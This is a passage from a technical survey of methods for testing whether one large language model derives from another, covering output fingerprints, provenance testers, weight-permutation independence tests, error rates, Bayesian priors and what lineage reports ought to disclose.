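A possible explanation is how the method treats prompts on which the suspect model outputs neither word. Unrelated models matched the source on only about 14% of prompts, compared with about 60% for derived models. Choosing between the two words at random would give a match on about half. The low figure would make sense if the program counts a missing answer as a mismatch, and then extra queries would give unrelated models more chances to produce a matching word. But the published formula counts a tie, including zero against zero, as a preference for the first word, which would usually be a match. Anyone relying on the test in a dispute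 would need to check which rule the code follows.

### Stemma: distinctive mistakes

Stemma uses ordinary multiple-choice questions and keeps those the source gets wrong in an unusual way. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, start with 3,000 questions from MMLU and ask each one four times, rotating the order of the options. They discard every question that the source answers correctly, because unrelated models often give the same correct answer. They also discard a question if any of the following is true:

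- The source doesn't choose the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations.
- On average, the source prefers another option to that one.
- Phi-3.5-mini, an unrelated model from Microsoft, chooses the same wrong option in at least half of the rotations.

They rank the remaining questions, putting first those on which the source clearly favours one option and Phi rarely chooses it, and keep the top 40. The suspect's score is the share of its 160 answers (40 questions in four rotations) that match the source's wrong options.

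One comparison in the paper shows the effect of choosing questions this way. The source was Qwen2.5-7B, and the suspects were its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model from the same developer. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

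The full benchmark used the same seven base models as Tang and colleagues' comparison, again with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Each stage of question selection improved the result:

| Questions used | AUC | Related pairs recognised at a false-positive rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 random questions | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random choice among those the source got wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
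| Random choice among those that pass every filter | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The 40 highest-ranked | 0.967 | 87.8% |

The likelihood ratio at the strict cutoff therefore rises from about 14 to about 88. A 1% false-positive rate allows six false positives among the 672 unrelated pairs. Only 96 of those pairs compare one Qwen family with another, so if all six false positives were among them, the false-positive rate for models from the same developer would be about 6%. A tester in a dispute about such models should use the rate for same-developer pairs.

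Stemma can also identify a model after its operator changes the system prompt or the sampling settings, whereas many output tests fail when a chat service adds text around the tester's prompt. A rival test that compares next-token choices had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received the bare prompt, slightly above Stemma's 0.965, but its AUC fell to 0.556 when the chat models received the prompt with their usual added text. However, Stemma's questions come from a public exam, so a thief could retrain the model on that exam to change its answers.

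Zhang, Safronov and Martin also re-ran LLMPrint on their benchmark and found an AUC of 0.516, barely better than chance. They used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and 200 search rounds instead of 1,000, because the full version would have taken more than 240 days of GPU time. The shorter search probably doesn't explain the low AUC, since Hu and colleagues still recognised 91% of derived models after 200 rounds. The chat wrapping explains part of the drop, but the AUC was still only 0.625 with bare prompts. Fewer word pairs and different suspect models may explain the rest. The re-test gives reason to doubt that LLMPrint's published error rates carry over to other models, but it doesn't show that the full method fails.

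### Favourite numbers and colours

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used much simpler prompts. He asked 165 models, through the OpenRouter marketplace, for things like a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. He used ten such tasks in four languages and usually asked each question 30 times. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47.

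He compared two models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. For example, a model that always answers 42 is at a distance of 0.31 from one that answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half. The distance between two models is the average over all tasks and languages.

When a model's answers were split in half, the two halves were typically 0.140 apart, while answers from two different models were typically 0.463 apart. At the cutoff where both error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. The test checks whether a service is running the model it advertises, which is easier than establishing lineage. Even on this easier task, comparing one suspect model with 164 others at that cutoff would produce about 12 false matches.

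Fingerprints also carried some information about lineage. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But only half of the models whose nearest neighbour was a Qwen model were themselves labelled Qwen. The other half, about 22 models, included MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from Xiaomi, and Ling-2.6-1T, from inclusionAI. Some could have an undisclosed Qwen ancestor, and others could have come to resemble Qwen in another way.

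| Comparison | Known relationship | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's Palmyra X5 and Qwen3-235B | None documented; Writer markets Palmyra as its own | 0.141 |
| Cogito v2.1 and three DeepSeek models | Cogito's makers started from DeepSeek V3 | 0.268–0.308 |
| Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B and Qwen models | Nemotron is a documented Llama derivative | 0.303 |
| GPT-4 from OpenAI and from Microsoft's Azure | Same model, different hosts | 0.392 |
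| Llama-3.2-3B from two hosts | Same model, different hosts | 0.716 |

Nemotron is the most important case for lineage because it descends from Llama but is closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. A tester using nearest neighbours would therefore name the wrong parent. Its distance from Qwen, about 0.3, is also within the range that separates Cogito from its documented ancestors, the DeepSeek models, so a distance of that size doesn't distinguish an ancestor from another company's model. Bruckner attributes Nemotron's result to heavy post-training, which overwrote the habits it had inherited from Llama. He did not test whether that training used text written by Qwen models, which could explain why Nemotron moved towards Qwen.

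Palmyra X5's similarity to Qwen3-235B is harder to dismiss as a coincidence, because the distance between them is about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Palmyra X5 could be a Qwen model, a lightly modified one, or a model trained closely on Qwen's outputs, and the fingerprint can't distinguish between these possibilities. Bruckner presents the result as a statistical deviation and makes no claim about intent. He did not notify companies before publishing, but he released the raw data so that they could contest the result. The earlier Palmyra model that shared nearly all its errors with text-unicorn is a separate case, and neither study establishes how the resemblance it found arose.

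Differences between hosts can make the test unreliable, as the last two rows of the table show. Hosts may compress a model or run it with different software, and for 10 of the 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, the distance was greater than for the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Testers should therefore get the source model's reference answers from several hosts before treating a large distance as evidence of independence.

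### Training on another model's outputs

If a student trained from random weights matched its teacher's probabilities on every prompt, the pair would get a perfect score on any output test, just as an exact copy would. Real students learn from a limited set of the teacher's answers, so they resemble it only partly, but this can still mislead a tester. In TokenPrint's ranking, for example, the closest match to one R1 distillation was another student of R1 with a different base model.

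Whether this counts as wrongdoing depends on what the rule or accusation covers. The table gives the usual reading of three simple rules, though a real licence may define its terms differently.

| What the developer did | Licence on the weights and modified copies | Terms that forbid training on outputs | Claim to have trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the source model | Applies | Doesn't apply, unless the training text included its outputs | False |
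| Trained a new model from random weights on the source's outputs | Doesn't apply, unless the licence also covers outputs | Applies if the developer accepted the terms | True of the weights |
| Fine-tuned a third company's model on the source's outputs | The third company's licence applies, not the source's | Applies if the developer accepted the terms | False |
| Trained from random weights on web text that happened to include the source's outputs | Doesn't apply | Hard to apply, since the developer may never have used the source | True |

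An accuser who says that a company "copied our model" should specify whether the company took weights or outputs. If the accusation is about weights, distillation could explain a high similarity score without any weights having been copied, though it may break other rules. If the accusation is about outputs, the accuser must prove distillation, and inherited weights are one of the other possible explanations for the score.

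Stemma's labels follow the weight-based definition. Its benchmark includes a Mistral-7B model trained on the outputs of R1-Qwen-32B and labels it a relative of Mistral, so flagging it as a Qwen descendant would be a false positive. Only six of the 56 models are distillations, too few to estimate how often a student is misidentified as its teacher's descendant.

A tester might be able to distinguish a student trained on a teacher's outputs from a fine-tuned copy by comparing resemblance across subjects. A student trained on a teacher's mathematics solutions should resemble it most in mathematics, whereas a lightly fine-tuned copy should resemble its source on nearly everything, including which colours it names as favourites. This comparison would give weaker evidence for a heavily retrained model, as Nemotron's answers illustrate. To test the method directly, researchers could train students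 from random weights on a known teacher's outputs and score them alongside the teacher's fine-tuned copies.

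## Choosing the comparison group and stating the error rate

A lineage test needs scores from models that the tester knows are unrelated, and the choice of those models determines which other explanations a high score can rule out. The number of separate models in the group also limits how low an error rate the tester can claim.

### Three null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that a test tries to rule out. Lineage testers use three, which differ in how much they assume two unrelated models have in common:

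- Under the chance null, the models have nothing in common. Shuffling the inputs, as in Gröger and colleagues' calibration, shows what scores to expect.
- Under the field null, the models share no weights but are as alike as unrelated models usually are. The scores come from reference models, which the tester knows to be unrelated to the source.
- Under the retraining null, the models share their data, architecture and recipe, and differ only in their random starting weights. The scores come from retrained copies of a model, or from a mathematical substitute for them.

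| Null rejected | What the rejection establishes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The models respond to the same inputs in related ways | Almost anything, including ordinary competence |
| Field | The models are more alike than the reference models are | Shared data or recipe, the same specialism, training on outputs, shared weights |
| Retraining | Shared data and recipe can't account for the similarity | Shared weights, and for tests on behaviour also training on outputs |

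Suppose a suspect model scores 0.45 against its alleged source on TokenPrint, the word-overlap test. The score is no evidence against the retraining null, because the three Pythia pairs that shared data but no weights averaged 0.48. It looks like strong evidence of lineage when compared with shuffled prompts, which give less than 0.1, or with pairs that have no known link, which averaged 0.22.

A paper's definition of "unrelated" can be broader than the pairs it tests. Zhang, Safronov and Martin, who developed Stemma, count two models as unrelated even if they are similar in architecture, training or performance, so their definition includes retrained copies. However, none of the seven base models in their benchmark is a retrained copy of another, so their false-positive rate applies only to the field null.

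Which null matters usually depends on the accused developer's defence. A claim to have trained an ordinary model on public web text can be tested with well-chosen reference models. If the developer instead claims to have followed the source's published recipe, only the retraining null is relevant.

### The Model Provenance Tester

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on the field null that needs only the suspect's generated text. They avoid a fixed cutoff, because the similarity between a model and its descendant depends on how heavily someone fine-tuned it. Instead, the suspect must agree with its alleged parent more often than with any reference model. The test works as follows:

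1. Collect incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, avoiding those with an obvious next word.
2. Give each sentence to the suspect and the alleged parent, and record the first token each produces. The share of the *T* prompts on which the tokens match is μ.
3. Calculate the same share for the suspect and each reference model, which gives μ₁, μ₂ and so on.
4. For each reference model, use a z-test to check whether μ is higher than μᵢ by more than chance. The usual formula is *z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*), where *p* is the average of the two shares.
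5. Sort the resulting p-values and apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits when there are more tests. With ten reference models, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05. Flag the pair only if every p-value passes.

When nobody has named a parent, the tester finds which of the candidate and reference models is most similar to the suspect, then tests whether that model is significantly more similar to the suspect than each of the others.

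Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the tester on two sets of models from Hugging Face. BENCH-A has ten pre-trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten fine-tuned versions of each. BENCH-B has 57 smaller pre-trained models and 383 known parent–child pairs. The table gives precision, the share of flagged pairs that are really related, and recall, the true-positive rate.

| Prompts per model | BENCH-A precision | BENCH-A recall | BENCH-B precision | BENCH-B recall |
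|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95% and recall between 80% and 90%. More prompts raise recall but lower precision, although more data normally makes a test more accurate. Nikolić and colleagues explain that a small sample reveals only strong similarities, which usually come from derivation, while a large one also reveals weaker similarities between unrelated models.

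The 5% significance level limits only the risk that a model's lead over the reference models in similarity to the suspect is due to chance in the choice of prompts. An unrelated model can still really resemble the suspect more than the reference models do, and with enough prompts, any real lead becomes significant, whatever its cause.

### How the reference models change the verdict

Pairs of pre-trained models in BENCH-B gave the same token on 33% of prompts on average. The closest pairs agreed far more often, with GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium matching on 64% of prompts, and GPT-2 medium and Megatron-GPT2 on 62%.

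From these figures, we can calculate what the tester would conclude if someone accused GPT-2 medium of being derived from GPT-2 large. The benchmark lists both as pre-trained models, so a flag would be a false positive. With 1,000 prompts and reference models that agree with GPT-2 medium at the average rate of 33%, *z* is about 14, which is very strong evidence against the null, and the tester flags the pair. Adding Megatron-GPT2 to the reference models gives a *z* of about 0.9 for that comparison, and the tester no longer flags the pair.

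More prompts could then reverse the result again. If the shares stayed at 64% and 62%, the gap would become significant at about 3,200 prompts, but it would still not come from derivation.

Nikolić and colleagues advise choosing reference models that match the alleged parent's domain and abilities. For a French-language model that writes Python, the best references would be other French models that write Python. General-purpose models would set the baseline too low and make ordinary similarities between specialists look suspicious. A reference model secretly derived from the alleged parent raises the baseline and hides real descendants.

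The team also drew smaller sets of reference models at random. With only four, precision fell to 55% on BENCH-A and below 10% on BENCH-B. They attribute the difference to BENCH-B's variety, since four random models are unlikely to include a suitable comparison for a medical or coding model.

Another possible cause is that the random draw sometimes removed the true parent. The main experiments used the full set of pre-trained models as the reference set, and a random four of 57 would include a given parent only 7% of the time. Without the parent, the tester would often flag the closest remaining model. If so, the figures show the risk of incomplete candidate lists as well as unsuitable references.

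When the experimenters named a single suspected parent, precision rose to almost 100%. But they chose each false parent at random, and a random model rarely resembles the model being tested. Real accusations usually begin because someone has noticed a resemblance, so the false parents in real disputes will be harder to reject.

The error counts given earlier from *Witness Overlap* come from re-running this tester on other models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* reports that the tester's recall is 89% on BENCH-A. It attributes the missed pairs to the pairwise comparisons, which do not reliably distinguish a weak trace of derivation from the reference models' similarity.

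### Testing against retrained copies

Zhu and colleagues built their tests on the retraining null. They call two models independent if their random starting weights were drawn separately, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Checking this directly would mean training the source again many times from new random starts, which is far too expensive for a large model. They found a way to get the same information from one finished model:

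1. The random starting weights of a layer's hidden units (its neurons) are equally likely to come in any order.
2. Ordinary training treats every position alike. If someone had shuffled the units before training, the same training run would have produced the same finished model with its units shuffled in the same way.
3. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore a model that the training run was equally likely to produce. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.
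4. The tester measures the similarity between the suspect and the source, and then between the suspect and each of *T* shuffled copies of the source. The similarity measure must depend on the order of the units, as the distance between corresponding weights does.
5. If the suspect is independent, the source's score is equally likely to have any rank among the *T* + 1 scores. The p-value is its rank from the top divided by *T* + 1, with ties broken at random.

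If the source outscores all 99 copies, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that an independent suspect would produce this result exactly 1% of the time.

Shared training data can't break the guarantee, because the shuffled copies reflect that data too. Two independent models may learn the same neurons from the same text, but there is no reason for those neurons to be in the same positions. Shared data therefore raises an independent model's similarity to the source and to its shuffled copies equally, on average.

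The proof makes assumptions about how the developer trained the source, but none about the suspect. A developer testing whether a suspect derives from its own model can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting the accused company. The proof would fail if the source's training set units' learning rates by their position, but standard methods such as Adam don't do this.

Ninety-nine copies can't give a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, one to one, and checks whether paired units have similar positions. The rank correlation between the positions is

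*r* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

where *h* is the number of units and *d*ᵢ is the difference in position for the *i*th pair. If nearly every unit is paired with the one in its own position, as in a lightly fine-tuned copy, *r* is close to 1. For independent models, *r* averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√*h*. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each feed-forward layer, so the standard deviation is about 0.008, and even a correlation of 0.05 would be six standard deviations above chance.

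The method then combines the p-values from all layers. A p-value of 0.2 is unremarkable in one layer, but 0.2 in each of 32 layers gives an overall p-value of about 0.001.

### Results of the independence tests

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of their 210 pairs, 69 share starting weights, and the tests identified all 69. The table compares Llama 2-7B with six of the other models. The output divergence is a logarithm, so a more negative value means the two models' next-token probabilities are more alike.

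| Model | Shares weights with Llama 2? | Output divergence (log) | p-value, 99 shuffled copies | p-value, matched units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (first generation) | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

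Both p-values separate the two groups cleanly, but output divergence doesn't, because the independently trained first-generation Llama is closer to Llama 2 in its outputs than any of the three descendants are.

The study also tests a pair of models that differ only in their random initialization and the order of their data, a comparison missing from the tests on hidden states. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset and tested them at four points in training. The matched-weights test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so it was far from flagging them.

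The exact tests need the weights of both models, and the models must have the same architecture. A thief can also defeat the tests by shuffling the hidden units after copying a model. This causes a missed detection but not a false accusation, because the p-value stays valid whatever the suspect's developer did.

Zhu and colleagues designed another version to withstand shuffling. In many models, each unit of a feed-forward layer has two sets of input weights, called the gate and up projections. The method pairs the two models' units twice, once using each projection, and checks whether the pairings agree. A thief who shuffles the units has to shuffle both projections the same way to keep the model working, so the pairings still agree. This version also works on models with different architectures and can identify which layers they share.

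This robust version has no proven error rate. On the 141 independent pairs, its outputs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. But the 21 models come from only six separately trained base models, which form just 15 pairs, and all six had different developers or data.

Convergence could undermine the robust test, but not the exact tests. If two independent models both learn a neuron for commas, its gate and up projections could both match, and the pairings would agree for that neuron without any shared weights. On the two OLMo models, the robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027 at successive points in training. Four valid p-values would include one as low as 0.027 about 10% of the time, so this could easily be chance. However, the last measurement came after 18 billion tokens, about 1% of Llama 2's training budget, so the experiment doesn't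 show what would happen after full training.

Rejecting independence also doesn't show how the models are related. Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B get a value of about 10⁻⁷⁰ on the robust test, but neither derives from the other, since Meta reported pruning both from Llama 3.1-8B. Determining which model derives from which takes another method. *Witness Overlap* describes one that identified the original model in all 22 test groups, each of which deliberately included one unrelated model, but the groups covered only the Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B families.

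*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gets exact p-values without the suspect's weights. It relies on the owner's record of the random order in which the source saw its training data. If the suspect has no connection to that training run, the real order should fit its behaviour no better than any other random order. A tester could check, for example, whether the suspect gives higher probabilities to text that the source saw late in training, then repeat the check with thousands of other random orders.

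A low p-value on this test shows that the suspect model depends on the owner's training run, and that dependence could include learning from the source model's outputs. The test could also flag two Pythia models of different sizes, which share no weights but saw the same text in the same order.

### From a flag to a probability of derivation

The probability that a flagged model really derives from the source depends on the likelihood ratio and on how probable derivation was before the test, called the prior. Bayes' rule combines them:

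odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

On LeafBench, where Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared SELF with REEF and ICS, REEF's likelihood ratio at a 1% false-positive rate was about 63. A prior of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 63 gives 0.64 to 1, a probability of 39%. The table repeats the calculation for all three methods.

| Method | Related pairs recognised at a 1% false-positive rate | Probability of derivation, prior 1 in 2 | Prior 1 in 100 | Prior 1 in 1,000 |
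|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 62.7% | 98% | 39% | 6% |
| ICS | 88.8% | 99% | 47% | 8% |
| SELF | 97.9% | 99% | 50% | 9% |

The prior probability of copying matters much more than the choice of method. If a leaked email already makes copying as likely as not, a flag from REEF is close to conclusive. If the suspect is one of a thousand scanned models, even a flag from SELF is wrong about 91% of the time. Perfect recall would barely help, because a test with a 1% false-positive rate can't have a likelihood ratio above 100.

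A better test therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate. The exact independence tests can provide this because their p-values are provably valid. A cutoff of 10⁻⁹ should flag one independent pair in a billion, and the matched-units version flagged all 69 related pairs at that cutoff. A false match would then be much more likely to come from a code error or an undisclosed shared random seed than from chance.

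By contrast, REEF at its original cutoff of 0.5 had a specificity of 0% in Tang and colleagues' comparison of six methods. Its likelihood ratio was 1, so a flag would leave a prior of 1 in 100 unchanged.

A benchmark's precision also depends on its prior, the share of tested pairs that are related. *Witness Overlap* reports a precision of 99.3% for the Model Provenance Tester on a benchmark where one pair in 16 was related. If one pair in 1,000 were related, the same error rates would give a precision of about 69%.

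### Screening many candidates

An owner may compare its model with every popular model on a public site. If the test has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 100 unrelated models is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Errors are rarely independent, because many of the 100 models may be fine-tuned versions of the same few bases. The chance of at least one false match is then lower, but the expected number is still one, so false matches come in groups. An accuser who finds five similar models flagged may take this as confirmation, but all five matches could come from the same error.

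To keep the chance of any false match below 5% across 100 models, the tester would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per comparison. Reporting the best result from several probe texts, layers or similarity measures has the same effect as screening more models and needs the same correction.

### Why 672 comparisons can amount to 21

TrFP made no false positives on 672 unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' comparison. When a test makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is the rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

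(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05

For *n* = 672, the upper limit is 0.4%. But the 672 model pairs come from 14 source models and 56 candidates in only seven families, which form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 family pairs with 32 comparisons each. If the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B get a low score, their instruction-tuned and quantised versions probably will too, so the other 31 comparisons between those families add little. For *n* = 21, the upper limit is 13%.

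The effective number of independent comparisons depends on how strongly the 32 comparisons within a pair of families are correlated. A standard formula for grouped data divides the total number of comparisons by 1 + 31*c*, where *c* is that correlation.

| Correlation within a pair of families | Effective number of comparisons | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 672 | 0.4% |
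| 0.1 | 164 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 13% |

Nobody has measured the correlation for TrFP. It is probably high, because most models in a family are light modifications of the same weights, and these tests work because such models score alike. The limit is therefore nearer 13% than 0.4%. Even counting 21 independent pairs may be too many, since each family appears in six of them, and one family with unusual scores would affect all six.

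With a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 13% gives a likelihood ratio of 7.5. With a prior of 1 in 100, a flag would then mean a 7% chance of derivation, compared with 69% if the false-positive rate were 0.4%. Both rates are worst-case limits. TrFP's real error rate could be much lower than either, but the comparison doesn't have enough separate models to establish that.

The evidence is weaker for closely related recipes. Three of the seven families are versions of Qwen, so only three of the 21 pairs compare models from the same developer. With no errors in those three pairs, the upper limit on the error rate is 63%. No pair contains models that differ only in their random start, so the comparison sets no limit for the retraining null.

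LeafBench has the same problem, since its seven base models also form only 21 pairs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports 149 model instances, but that number includes the same models running with different system prompts or search tools. One unusual pair of base models could produce most of the false positives at the 1% level.

Adding separately trained bases would lower the upper limit on the error rate, but adding more fine-tuned versions of the same bases would barely change it. A test that made no errors on 25 separately trained models, which form 300 pairs, would have an upper limit of about 1%. An error-free test would need about 78 models to reach 0.1%. Some collections of separately trained models already exist, including the 57 pre-trained models of BENCH-B, but these models are much smaller than those in current disputes.

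### What a lineage report should disclose

A reader can check an accusation only if the accuser reports how the comparison was made as well as the score. A lineage report should state:

- Whether the claim is that the suspect inherited weights from the source, that the two share an ancestor, or that one learned from the other's outputs.
- Which null the test rejected. If it was the field null, the report should name every reference model, give its score and explain why it was chosen. The list should include the closest unrelated models available, especially others from the same developer or trained on the same data.
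- The probe inputs, layer, similarity measure and preprocessing, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, and whether the accuser fixed them before seeing any scores.
- How many suspects, sources, probe sets and settings the accuser tried, including those that gave no match.
- Where the cutoff came from, and whether the accuser chose it on models other than those used to measure the error rate. SELF's cutoff of 24 was the most accurate on LeafBench itself, although accuracy stayed above 99% for cutoffs between 22 and 26.
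- The errors as counts, with the number of separately trained base models behind them and an upper limit calculated from that number.
- The probability of derivation for a range of priors, since the accused and the accuser will rarely agree on one.
- Which changes to a model would hide its origin from the test, so that readers don't mistake a low score for proof of independence.

Some of these conflict with keeping the probes secret, which protects TrFP and AttnDiff from evasion. An accuser could resolve this by giving the probes to an independent examiner before the test. The examiner could then repeat the test and run it on reference models that the accused developer suggests.

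If TrFP flagged a suspect from outside the seven families, the result would need a statement like this: "The score was above the cutoff of 0.5. None of the unrelated pairs in the benchmark reached that cutoff, but they represent only 21 pairs of model families, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 13%. The benchmark included no models that differ only in their random start."
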